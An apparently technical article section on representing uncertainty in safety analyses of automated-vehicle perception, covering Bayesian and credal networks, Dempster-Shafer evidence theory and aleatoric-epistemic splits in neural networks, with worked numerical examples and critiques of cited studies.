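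The example of the forgotten weather shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose every scene contains 100 bright objects and the misses are independent once the weather is fixed. In rain, the detector misses 8% of the objects, and the test flags 82% of the scenes. In sunshine, it misses 4%, and the test still flags 21% of the scenes, purely by chance. If 82.5% of the scenes are sunny, 15% rainy and 2.5% snowy, which are the proportions for bright objects in the original network, slightly more than half of all flagged scenes are sunny.

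A stricter limit, such as nine or more misses, would flag just 2% of the sunny scenes, but it would also lower the share of rainy scenes caught to 41%. No limit can separate sunny scenes from rainy ones cleanly, because their numbers of misses overlap.

Adee repeats the admission in his thesis and says that the experts only partly solve the problem, by marking some flagged scenes as random. The mark means only that the experts could not think of a cause, and Adee says that an unknown triggering condition may still be present. The 29 scenes they attributed to chance are therefore aleatory only in Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's sense, in which uncertainty is aleatory if the modeller sees no way to reduce it.

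### One cell with two miss probabilities

Once traffic density was in the graph as a confounder, Adee recalculated the effect of occlusion by intervention. He averaged the miss rates of largely occluded cars at each traffic density, weighting each rate by how common that density was overall.

Adee singles out a cell 40 to 60 metres along the road and 30 to 40 metres to the side, where the probability of missing a largely occluded car is 0.79 by association and 0.95 by intervention. He writes that if the safety team had set a limit of 0.8, they might have wrongly accepted the system based on the first figure. The limit is illustrative and probably far too high for real use, but the same mistake could happen with a realistic one.

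In Adee's cell, intervention gives a higher number than association, which is unexpected. If heavy traffic hides cars and also makes the detector miss more of them, largely occluded cars will come disproportionately from heavy traffic, and association should give the higher number. This happened in the network of Gansch and colleagues, where association overstated the benefit of removing occlusion. At least one of these relationships must therefore be reversed in Adee's cell. The thesis reports that heavy traffic went with fewer misses close to the recording car and more misses farther away, but it does not connect this pattern to the cell's result.

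Adee also doesn't say how many cars the two probabilities are based on, and an invented example shows why this matters. Suppose the cell contained 19 largely occluded cars. Three were in light traffic, and the detector missed all of them. The other 16 were in heavy traffic, and it missed 12. By association, the miss probability is 15/19, or 0.79. If 80% of all cars in the cell appeared in light traffic, the probability by intervention is

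$$0.8 \times \tfrac{3}{3} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{12}{16} = 0.95$$

These two numbers match those in the thesis, but the second depends heavily on three cars. If the detector had found just one of them, the result by intervention would have been 0.68, and the system would have passed under either calculation.

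## How can uncertainty about the probabilities themselves be put into the network?

In a table of relative frequencies, the entry for misses is zero whether a detector missed none of 10 cars or none of 10,000. In both cases, a miss is impossible in the network.

Engineers can represent uncertainty about a probability by replacing the single number with a probability distribution over its possible values, an interval, or weights that leave part of the total unassigned to any one state.

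### A distribution for each table entry

A second-order probability is a distribution over the value of an unknown probability, like the curves that Kaplan and Garrick drew for frequencies. The more tightly it concentrates around one value, the more certain its owner is of that value, as *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) explains. For an outcome with two states, such as a miss or a detection, modellers usually choose a Beta distribution. Its height at a miss rate $p$ is proportional to

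$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ work like counts of misses and detections. Engineers choose starting values that express what they believe before the test, which is their prior. They then add the observed misses to $\alpha$ and the observed detections to $\beta$. If both start at 1, the curve is flat and every miss rate is equally credible. After $r$ misses and $s$ detections, the average of the curve is

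$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

These are the results for four records. The true miss rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound in the last column.

| Record | Relative frequency | Average of the curve | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 misses in 10 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.24 |
| 0 misses in 10,000 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 3 misses in 12 | 0.25 | 0.286 | 0.49 |
| 3,000 misses in 12,000 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.257 |

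A node with more than two states needs a Dirichlet distribution, which has one count for each state. Suppose engineers start with a count of 1 each for sun, rain and snow, then record six sunny drives, three rainy ones and no snowy ones. The average probabilities are 7/12, 4/12 and 1/12, so snow still has a probability of about 8%. According to *SOLBP* (2022), when every record is complete, the uncertainty about a table splits into separate Dirichlet distributions, one for each row. Modellers usually leave out these distributions and treat the estimated entries as exact.

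The flat prior noticeably biases the estimates when data are scarce. It adds one imaginary miss and one imaginary detection to every row, and the rows of the lidar network had only about nine real cars each. If the detector really missed 10% of cars, the estimates would average about 17%. The prior pulls every estimate towards one half, so it makes the detector look better than it is in circumstances where it misses most cars.

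Engineers can choose a more suitable prior than the flat one. If they expect a miss rate of 10% and give that expectation as much weight as observations of ten cars, they start with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 9$. Ten detections without a miss then give an average of 5% and an upper bound of 15%, compared with 8% and 24% from the flat prior. After 10,000 detections, the two priors give almost identical results.

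### The average is enough for one car

Putting a distribution in every entry changes less than one might expect. The probability of a complete set of states is a product with one entry from each node's table, so no row appears in it twice. If the engineers' uncertainties about the rows are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

$$E\Big[\prod_i \theta_i\Big] = \prod_i E[\theta_i]$$

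Here $\theta_i$ is the uncertain entry from the table of node $i$. The probability that the detector misses the next car is a sum of such products, so it depends only on the averages. A network with a single number in each entry would give the same prediction if each number were the average of that entry's curve.

Engineers who use second-order probabilities therefore have to report not only the average but also the spread, which matters whenever one unknown probability affects many events. Averages are not enough even for a single trip if the same unknown, such as the failure rate shared by two identical sensors, appears in two probability tables.

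The spread also shows where to test next. Suppose 20% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in rain. In dry weather the detector missed 40 of 1,000 pedestrians, and in rain it missed none of 10. With flat priors, the average miss rates are 4.1% in dry weather and 8.3% in rain. The overall miss rate then averages 4.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. Uncertainty about the miss rate in rain accounts for about 90% of the variance, so even unlimited testing in dry weather would remove only about a tenth of it.

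### Carrying the spread through a calculation

In that example, the two uncertain rates could be treated separately. In a larger network, the same uncertain entry contributes to many intermediate results, and a program has to track these connections.

Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits*, illustrate this with a burglar alarm. A burglary or an earthquake sets off the alarm, and John calls if he hears it. The average probabilities are 10% for a burglary, 20% for an earthquake and 70% for John hearing the alarm. If John calls, the probability of a burglary is

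$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.28 \times 0.7} \approx 0.36$$

where 0.28 is the probability that at least one of the two causes occurs. John's hearing appears above and below the line and cancels out, so the answer would be the same if he were half deaf. But a program that treats the top and bottom as independent will count the uncertainty about his hearing twice, when it should not count it at all.

Cerutti and colleagues' method avoids this by calculating the covariance of the intermediate results, which measures how they vary together. It then describes the answer with a Beta distribution with the right average and variance. For the burglary, the standard deviation is a little over 20 percentage points.

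They tested the method on simulated networks by drawing the true probabilities at random, generating 10, 50 or 100 observations, and comparing each method's actual error with the error it predicted for itself. These are the results for one network, where the error is the typical distance between an estimated probability and the true one:

| Method | Actual error, 10 observations | Predicted error | Actual error, 100 observations | Predicted error |
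|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta distributions with covariances | 0.151 | 0.147 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| Beta distributions treated as independent | 0.151 | 0.186 | 0.054 | 0.097 |
| Intervals | 0.163 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Evidence theory | 0.154 | 0.087 | 0.060 | 0.026 |

Tracking the covariances gives predicted errors close to the actual ones. An engineer can avoid the need for a special algorithm by repeatedly drawing a complete set of tables from the Beta distributions and calculating the answer for each set. About 200 draws gave comparable accuracy.

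The test favours the Beta methods, though, because the true probabilities came from the same flat distribution that these methods used as a prior. Real miss rates are mostly small, so they don't follow a flat distribution. The results therefore show that the calculation works when the prior is right, but they are weaker evidence of how it performs with sparse data and a poorly chosen prior.

Cerutti and colleagues also assumed complete records, but some of the lidar labels gave a car's occlusion as "unknown". Missing values make the uncertain entries correlated. *Uncertain Bayesian Networks* (2022) compares three ways of learning both the averages and the covariances of these entries from incomplete records.

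One established second-order method is exact only for networks in which at most one path connects any two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows. It is not exact for the seven-node perception network of Gansch and colleagues, because traffic density affects the fusion node through both sensors. *SOLBP* develops a second-order version of loopy belief propagation, an approximate method for networks with more than one path between two nodes.

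### Intervals instead of distributions

A Beta distribution requires engineers to say how credible each miss rate is. If they would rather not, they can replace each table entry with an interval. A Bayesian network with intervals in its tables is called a credal network.

Suppose 10% to 30% of encounters happen in rain, and the miss rate is 3% to 5% in dry weather and 0% to 17% in rain. The lowest overall miss rate combines 30% rain with the lower end of both miss rates, and the highest combines 30% rain with the upper ends:

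$$0.7 \times 0.03 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.021 \qquad 0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.17 = 0.086$$

The overall rate therefore lies between 2.1% and 8.6%. Unlike a Beta distribution, this range is guaranteed to contain the true rate if the graph is right and each input's interval contains its true value, wherever those values lie within their intervals and however they are related. In larger networks, the extremes also occur when each input is at one end or the other of its interval, but the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of parents.

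The guarantee is only as good as the intervals that go in. For $r$ misses among $N$ cars, Cerutti and colleagues use

$$\left[\frac{r}{N+2},\ \frac{r+2}{N+2}\right]$$

This gives an interval of 0 to 0.17 for no misses in 10 cars and 0 to 0.0002 for no misses in 10,000, so it distinguishes the two records. Each interval contains the average miss rates you would get from every possible prior with the weight of two cars. It therefore reflects disagreement about the prior but not chance variation in the sample. A detector with a true miss rate of 20% has an 11% chance of finding all ten cars, and the interval would then exclude the true rate. For 3,000 misses in 12,000 cars, the interval is less than 0.0002 wide, although the standard deviation of the Beta distribution is 0.004.

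Engineers who want the guarantee must therefore start with wider intervals, which worsens the method's main drawback, that the resulting range can be too wide to be useful. Suppose four things must go wrong for a collision to happen, and the engineers know each probability to within a factor of two either way. The highest possible product of the four probabilities is 256 times the lowest. If the engineers instead treat the errors in the four estimates as independent, with a 95% chance that each is within a factor of two, the 95% range for the product spans only a factor of about 16, because the errors rarely all go in the same direction. Li and colleagues found that even modest intervals for a structure's strength and load gave a range of failure probabilities too wide to use.

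Whether 256 is too pessimistic depends on why the engineers are unsure. In an e-mail exchange after Kaizer's talk, Scott Ferson asks whether it is reasonable to assume independence just because the dependence is unknown. He thinks that much epistemic uncertainty is bias of unknown size and direction. For example, if the people who labelled the recordings overlooked cars in fog, every miss rate in the table might be too low, and the errors would not cancel. As a compromise, Ullrika Sahlin suggests widening a subjective probability into an imprecise one where she has reservations, and letting it narrow again as knowledge grows.

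In simulations by Cerutti and colleagues, the interval method overestimated the error in all three networks. This is partly expected, because it is designed to bound the answer rather than predict its typical error.

### Belief and plausibility

An engineer who sees a blurred figure in fog may be sure that it is a pedestrian or a cyclist but have no idea which. If the engineer gives each a probability of one half, those are the same probabilities that someone would give after counting equal numbers of both on that road. Evidence theory, also called Dempster-Shafer theory, distinguishes these cases by letting the engineer assign weight to a set of states without dividing it among them. The weights, called masses, add up to 1.

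Two numbers then describe how well the evidence supports a statement $B$, which is itself a set of states:

$$\mathrm{bel}(B) = \sum_{A \subseteq B} m(A) \qquad \mathrm{pl}(B) = \sum_{A \cap B \neq \emptyset} m(A)$$

The belief in $B$ is the sum of the masses of all sets $A$ that lie entirely within $B$, and the plausibility is the sum of the masses of all sets that overlap $B$. For the figure in the fog, all the mass is on the set "pedestrian or cyclist", so the belief that it is a pedestrian is 0 and the plausibility is 1. Someone with reliable counts would put a mass of 0.5 on each state, so belief and plausibility would both be 0.5.

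Gansch and Adee put such masses into a Bayesian network with two nodes, the object in front of a camera and the output of the software that classifies it. They give a car a probability of 0.6, a pedestrian 0.3 and an unknown object 0.1. The table for the classifier is:

| Classifier's output | If the object is a car | If it is a pedestrian | If it is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Car" | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0 |
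| "Pedestrian" | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "Car or pedestrian" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| "None" | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.7 |

The classifier never outputs "car or pedestrian". That row holds the mass that the engineers cannot divide between the two outputs because they do not know the classifier well enough. The belief that the output is "car" is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.005 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.5415$$

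and the undivided mass is

$$0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.065$$

Adding the two gives a plausibility of 0.6065. The classifier will therefore output "car" with a probability somewhere between about 0.54 and 0.61.

The table contains a mistake, because its column for unknown objects adds up to only 0.9. If the missing 0.1 belongs to "car or pedestrian", the plausibility is 0.62. If it belongs to "none", the plausibility stays at 0.61.

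The range for each probability depends on which sets get mass. In the table, the probability that the classifier mistakes a pedestrian for a car lies between 0.005 and 0.055, an elevenfold range. But the probability that it reports nothing when a pedestrian is there is exactly 0.045, because no undivided mass includes "none". The table therefore treats the false negative rate as certain, though it is probably harder to know than the rate of mistaking pedestrians for cars. Putting some mass on "pedestrian or none" would give the false negative rate a range too.

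### A separate measure for the unknown

A wide gap between belief and plausibility shows that knowledge is missing, but not what kind. The engineers might need more test drives with familiar objects, or they might need to find out what else is on the road. Adee, Munk, Gansch and Liggesmeyer proposed the extended evidential network in 2020 to separate these two cases. It uses the graph of a Bayesian network, but its tables hold masses, and it adds a state $u$ for everything the engineers have not considered.

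Adee describes the method in his thesis. It sorts the sets of states into three groups and calculates a separate plausibility from each:

1. Sets of several known states, such as "detected or not detected", represent epistemic uncertainty.
2. The set that contains only $u$ represents ontological uncertainty.
3. Sets that combine $u$ with known states represent a mixture of the two.

Each plausibility is the belief plus the masses of the overlapping sets in that group. In Adee's example, occlusion and reflections affect the performance of a lidar, which affects whether the system detects a car. Experts supplied the masses, which gave these results for detection:

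| Lidar performance | Belief | Epistemic plausibility | Ontological plausibility | Mixed plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not specified | 0.40 | 0.568 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Low | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The epistemic gap is 0.20 when the lidar performs badly and 0.10 when it performs well. Adee concludes that the engineers should gather better evidence about detection at low performance. The mixed gap is 0.20 in both cases, so it can't be used to decide which case needs better evidence.

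The ontological plausibility equals the belief in every row. This will always be the case, because a known state such as "detected" cannot overlap with a set that contains only $u$, so that set adds nothing to the belief. The measure was meant to isolate ontological uncertainty, but it cannot show any for the known states, which are the only ones the method covers.

The meaning of $u$ is also unclear in this example. A system either detects a car or doesn't, so the experts can't have overlooked a third outcome. The extra state makes more sense in Gansch and Adee's network, where it describes the object in front of the camera.

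Adee acknowledges that the probability of the unknown state is an expert's guess and that recorded data have no label for it. He writes that evidence theory may be difficult to use when an analysis centres on data, and his lidar study used ordinary probabilities.

### When two sensors contradict each other

Evidence theory also uses Dempster's rule to combine evidence from several sources. The rule multiplies the masses that two sources assign to sets of states, and gives each product to the states that the two sets have in common. It discards the products of sets with no state in common and scales up the rest so that the masses again add up to 1.

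This can give a badly wrong result when sensors conflict. Suppose a camera gives a mass of 0.99 to "cyclist" and 0.01 to "nothing there", while a lidar gives 0.99 to "truck" and 0.01 to "nothing there". The only state to which both sensors give any mass is "nothing there", with a product of 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and scales the 0.0001 up to 1, so the combined result is complete certainty that the road is clear, even though each sensor gave a mass of 0.99 to an obstacle.

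Yager's rule avoids this by moving the conflicting mass to the set of all states. In the example, "nothing there" keeps its mass of 0.0001, and "cyclist" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.9999. This is much safer, but it gives the car only a warning that something is wrong.

One defence of Dempster's rule is that the fault lies in the masses, not the rule. The camera gave no mass to "truck", which rules a truck out completely, and the lidar did the same for "cyclist". If both sensors are right, the road must be empty, and multiplying ordinary probabilities would give the same result. But no real sensor is that reliable. If the engineers keep 10% of each sensor's mass on the set of all states, to allow for a fault, Dempster's rule gives a belief of about 0.47 to a cyclist, 0.47 to a truck and 0.01 to an empty road. The defence works here, but the result depends heavily on the 10%,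 which somebody has to choose.

Patel and Jung (2025), in *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, chose Yager's rule because their evidence conflicted strongly. They studied a car with a lidar that is about to overtake a cyclist on a country road, in rain and patchy fog, while a truck approaches. The possible outcomes were a detected cyclist, a detected truck, a false negative and a false positive. They considered ten sources of uncertainty, including rain, fog, the road surface and the quality of the neural network's training, and derived the masses from simulation data.

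They then ranked the sources by the gap between plausibility and belief. They classed rain, lidar performance and surface type as high impact, and fog, reflections and scattering of the laser signal as low impact. The cutoffs between categories were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the gaps, so some sources would rank as high even if all the gaps were small.

A second analysis measured how much belief and plausibility varied for each source. Rain again scored high, but so did scattering, which the first ranking had placed in the lowest group. The priorities therefore depend on the measure. Yager's rule makes them harder to set, because it turns disagreement between sources into undivided mass. The gap between belief and plausibility can then be wide even if each source is quite certain, and more data about any one of them might not narrow it.

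Patel and Jung acknowledge that their conclusions are sensitive to the initial assumptions and the rule of combination, that assigning masses is subjective, and that the analysis ignores changes over time. They suggest comparing the model's predictions with real-world data. That would be the more important test, since the study did not check whether the true detection rates lie between belief and plausibility.

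### The Bayesian objection

Many statisticians see no need for intervals or undivided mass. Ferson, who disagrees with them, reports that even committed Bayesians distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty but think probability distributions should represent both.

The Bayesian case rests largely on the need to make decisions. Suppose a design is acceptable only if the classifier outputs "car" with a probability of at least 0.58. A belief of 0.54 and a plausibility of 0.61 don't show whether the design is acceptable. Somebody has to decide how to treat the undivided 0.065, and a Bayesian would say that this person is implicitly assigning a probability. Howard's argument about consistent bets leads to the same conclusion, because it requires a single probability for a single event.

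Supporters of evidence theory reply that a probability distribution can imply knowledge nobody has. Suppose an engineer knows nothing about the failure probability $p$ of each of two identical sensors and gives it a flat distribution. The probability that both fail is $p^2$, and her distribution implies a one-half chance that $p^2$ is below 0.25. But she knows nothing about $p^2$ either, and a flat distribution for $p^2$ would make that chance one quarter, so she can't use flat distributions for both.

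In a related example, Ferson adds two quantities for which we know only the bounds. If each lies between 0 and 1, we can conclude only that the sum lies between 0 and 2. Many analysts would assume two independent flat distributions, which makes a sum near 1 the most likely and leaves only a 0.5% chance of a sum above 1.9. These assumptions make the analysts fairly confident about the sum even though they have learned nothing new about either quantity.

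Patel and Jung prefer evidence theory partly because it needs no prior probabilities, which can be hard to justify. This argument is weak on its own, since the masses used in evidence theory need justifying too.

For table entries based on counts, the Bayesian approach seems stronger. The prior matters less as data accumulate, and simulations by Cerutti and colleagues show that the resulting spread can match the actual errors. In the same test, the evidence-theory network predicted errors less than half their true size after 100 observations, which would have left engineers who relied on it badly overconfident. The network used an approximate method, so this result counts against that method more than against evidence theory as a whole.

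The supporters' reply is stronger when there are no data. Safety engineers can then use the worse end of the range, such as 0.055 for the chance that the classifier mistakes a pedestrian for a car, instead of dividing the mass. However, using several worst cases in a row soon produces the same unusable bounds as a credal network.

### Does an "unknown" state measure ignorance?

Gansch and Adee's probability of 0.1 for an unknown object is a guess, with no counts behind it and no interval whose end could be used instead. This guess determines whether the engineers should worry more about unfamiliar objects or about the ones they trained the classifier to recognise. According to their table, the classifier reports "none" for about 11% of all objects, and about 63% of those objects are unknown. If the probability of an unknown object were 0.01, with cars and pedestrians still in a ratio of two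 to one, the classifier would report "none" for about 5% of objects, and only 14% of those would be unknown.

A measurement can replace part of the guess. If people examine 1,000 recorded objects and find none outside the two classes, the flat prior gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% for the share of such objects. Uncertainty about this share is ordinary epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with more recordings. Adee accepts this, writing that any algorithm that quantified ontological uncertainty would by definition make it epistemic. The bound applies only to roads like those in the recordings, and only while the traffic stays the same. Adee gives the example of the e-scooter, which was not part of road traffic a decade earlier.

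The entries in the column for unknown objects are harder to measure. The 0.7 is the probability that the classifier reports nothing when it encounters an object nobody has thought of, averaged over all such objects. A kangaroo and an overturned lorry would share that number, but there is no reason to expect the classifier to treat them alike. Engineers could test it on both, but each would then become a known object with its own column, and the 0.7 would still cover everything they had not tested. Engineers can use the unknown state to see how much a result would change if unfamiliar objects were more common, but a probability that someone has simply chosen for that state is not a measurement of what the engineers don't know.

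## Can a perception network measure its own lack of knowledge?

Gansch and Adee gave unknown objects a probability of 0.1, which stays the same for every image. A number that changed with the image would be more useful, because it could be low for an ordinary pedestrian in daylight and high for a kangaroo. Machine-learning researchers have tried to get such a number from the perception network.

The network's estimate of its own lack of knowledge would differ from the engineers' uncertainty about the detector, which concerns a miss rate over many encounters. The estimate concerns a single image and is calculated from that image and the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After 10,000 test encounters, the engineers can be nearly certain that a detector misses 1% of pedestrians, even though the network gives a probability of only 0.5 for one blurred figure. A network can also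 give 0.99 for every object on a road where nobody has tested it. The engineers therefore have to test the estimate as they would any other output.

### Splitting one bit between two networks

An ordinary classifier gives one set of probabilities for each image, and it can give a high probability to a wrong answer. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), an early survey of the subject, shows two photographs that a well-known network misclassified, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% probability and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

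A common remedy is to train an ensemble of networks of the same kind, each from different random starting weights, and compare their answers. A Bayesian neural network instead uses a single network and replaces each weight with a probability distribution. A computer draws many sets of weights from these distributions and calculates an answer from each. Both methods produce a second-order probability for a single image.

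The usual way to split the uncertainty uses entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is. For a yes-or-no question with probability $p$ of "yes", the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when $p$ is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. If $M$ members give the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, with average $\bar p$, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

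$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The sum is the average entropy of the members, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. It is the uncertainty you would expect to remain if you knew which member was right. The remainder $I$ is the mutual information, which they call epistemic uncertainty. It is how much you would expect to learn about the answer by finding out which member was right, and it is zero when all the members agree.

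Suppose two members estimate the probability that an object is a pedestrian:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total entropy | Average entropy ("aleatoric") | Mutual information ("epistemic") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.08 bit | 0.92 bit |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bit | 0.08 bit | 0 |

The combined probability is one half in both of the first two rows. The split shows whether the members agree that the image is ambiguous or contradict each other, which a single network cannot show.

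Now suppose the object in the last row is a kangaroo, and the training images contained none. Both members give 0.99 for a pedestrian, so the measured epistemic part is zero even though the answer is wrong. The members have the same design and were trained on the same images, so they can share a weakness, much like two identical sensors from one factory. Mutual information measures disagreement, so it can't detect missing knowledge when the members give the same answer.

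### Road scenes and living rooms

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, helped bring the distinction into work on camera images. They approximated a Bayesian network with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units each time it processes an image. They ran each image through the network 50 times and measured how much the outputs varied.

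They also trained networks to estimate the aleatoric part directly. For a network that predicts the distance $y$ to an object, the method adds a second output $\sigma$ and trains both outputs to minimise

$$\frac{(y - \hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted distance. A large $\sigma$ reduces the penalty for a bad prediction but increases the second term, so the best $\sigma$ matches the typical size of the error. If the predictions for reflective surfaces are usually off by about three metres, the network learns to output a $\sigma$ of about three for them. Nobody has to label the images with their uncertainty. But the network learns $\sigma$ only from training images, and nothing in this formula makes it correct for a scene unlike any of them.

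Kendall and Gal then varied the amount of training data. Their road-scene networks labelled every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and they tested these networks on other road scenes and on pictures of rooms:

| Share of road images used in training | Test images | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Road scenes | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| One half | Road scenes | 0.156 | 1.66 |
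| All | Road scenes | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| All | Rooms | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The epistemic estimate fell as the training data grew and rose almost ninefold for the rooms, as it should. Kendall and Gal concluded that the aleatoric estimate stays roughly constant and does not increase on unfamiliar data. Their depth networks support this conclusion, with an aleatoric estimate of 0.485 on familiar scenes and 0.461 on rooms. In the road-scene results, however, the aleatoric estimate more than doubled on the rooms.

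A living room also looks very different from a street, so it is a much easier test than light fog on a familiar road. The method was slow, too. One pass over an image took 150 milliseconds on the hardware of the time, and 50 passes often took 50 times as long, or more than seven seconds.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey divides epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty and model uncertainty, which helps explain the kangaroo example. Approximation uncertainty is doubt about whether training has found the best network of the chosen kind. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether that kind of network is suitable. An ensemble whose members all have the same design can show some of the approximation uncertainty, but it includes no other kind of network whose predictions could reveal model uncertainty.

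The survey also warns that "reducible" is a vague term, because an extra input can separate two classes that previously overlapped, much as recording the weather split one miss rate into three. A recent review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), accordingly calls the entropy split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

### Do the two numbers move separately?

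If average entropy measured chance, it should not fall steadily as a network gets more training data. Wimmer and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects such as cars and animals. They used ensembles of ten networks and an approximate Bayesian method that draws ten variations of one trained network. They increased the training data from 1% to 100% of the available images.

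In three of the four combinations of method and dataset, the "aleatoric" part started high and fell as the data grew, so some of what it measured at the start was lack of knowledge. This happens because the members' probabilities are only estimates. Networks trained on few examples may give probabilities near one half, and the formula counts the resulting uncertainty as chance.

The researchers also shrank the images, at one stage to three by three pixels. The aleatoric part rose, as expected, but the epistemic part mostly stayed very low, even when the networks performed badly. When they tested random polygons on networks trained on rectangles, the Bayesian method put nearly all the extra uncertainty in the epistemic part, while the ensemble raised both parts.

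These experiments were small, with three runs each. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested many more methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Twelve of their methods produce both an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate. They calculated the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if both estimates put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods and as high as 0.99 for some. On the smaller set of object images, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

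The estimates could be highly correlated and still be correct, because ambiguous photographs might also be rare in the training data, which would make both kinds of uncertainty high for the same images. Mucsányi and colleagues checked this by comparing the epistemic estimates with how much human annotators disagreed about each photograph. For a related way of splitting the uncertainty, they put the unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less, so most of the correlation must come from the methods.

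The conversion of raw scores into probabilities probably contributes. A network first calculates a raw score, here the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then converts it into a probability. Suppose the scores of two members differ by 1. If the scores are −0.5 and 0.5, the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62, the average entropy is 0.96 bit and the mutual information is 0.044 bit. If the scores are 3.5 and 4.5, the probabilities are 0.971 and 0.989, the average entropy is 0.14 bit and the mutual information is 0.003 bit. Both parts of the entropy are much larger for the image with probabilities near one half, even though the raw scores differ by the same amount.

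Larger networks may not be better at measuring their own lack of knowledge. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites earlier findings that the epistemic part of uncertainty can vanish as networks grow, so the total increasingly follows the aleatoric part alone.

### No agreed answer to check against

Researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is, as Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci show in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post for the 2025 ICLR conference. This disagreement makes the tests harder to interpret. Suppose training has left only two models, one certain that an image shows a pedestrian and one certain that it does not. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum of 1 bit if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that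 still fit the data. Some researchers instead define it by the distance from the training data, which this example does not specify.

Uncertainty can also change between aleatory and epistemic while a system is working. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can ask a follow-up question, so that missing information is irreducible at one moment and reducible at the next. A car can similarly slow down and take another picture from closer up. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the two words for loose communication but ask researchers to state which task an estimate is for, such as deciding when to reject a prediction.

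Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the two labels cannot cover everything researchers want to measure, including how unsure a model is, how much more data would help, how well the model predicts and how variable the data are. In their view, mutual information is at best an estimate of how far the model's uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, and it can be a poor one.

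Mutual information can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. As an extreme case, suppose a Bayesian model has no information about a kind of object, so every probability of "pedestrian" between 0 and 1 is equally credible. The total entropy is 1 bit, which splits into an average entropy of 0.72 bit and mutual information of 0.28 bit. If 99.9% of such objects are pedestrians, enough data would reduce the entropy to about 0.01 bit, so 0.99 bit was reducible. If only half are pedestrians, none of the entropy was reducible. The 0.28 bit is the correct average reduction over all the probabilities in the model, but it can be far off for the objects that the car actually meets.

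Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the expected loss, under the model's predictions, of the best available action. How much of it can be reduced depends on the learning method and on how people collect new data, so more daytime images may not improve a detector's performance at night. They warn that a model's uncertainty alone does not show whether the model is trustworthy, and that judging this requires a check against outside data.

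Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tried to supply a correct answer for such tests. They took real input data but generated the outcomes themselves, so they could calculate which underlying functions were still plausible after any given sample. They then defined epistemic uncertainty as the extra error that a particular predictor should expect across those functions. For squared errors it has two parts:

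$$\text{epistemic uncertainty} = \mathrm{Var}(f) + (E[f] - \hat y)^2$$

Here $f$ is the true average outcome, which the sample does not fully determine, and $\hat y$ is the prediction. Suppose distances of 40 and 44 metres are equally plausible given the data, and two ensemble members predict 49 and 51. The variance of the plausible distances is 4 and the squared gap between their average and the ensemble's average is $(42-50)^2 = 64$, so the epistemic uncertainty is 68. The variance between the members is only 1, because both overestimate the distance.

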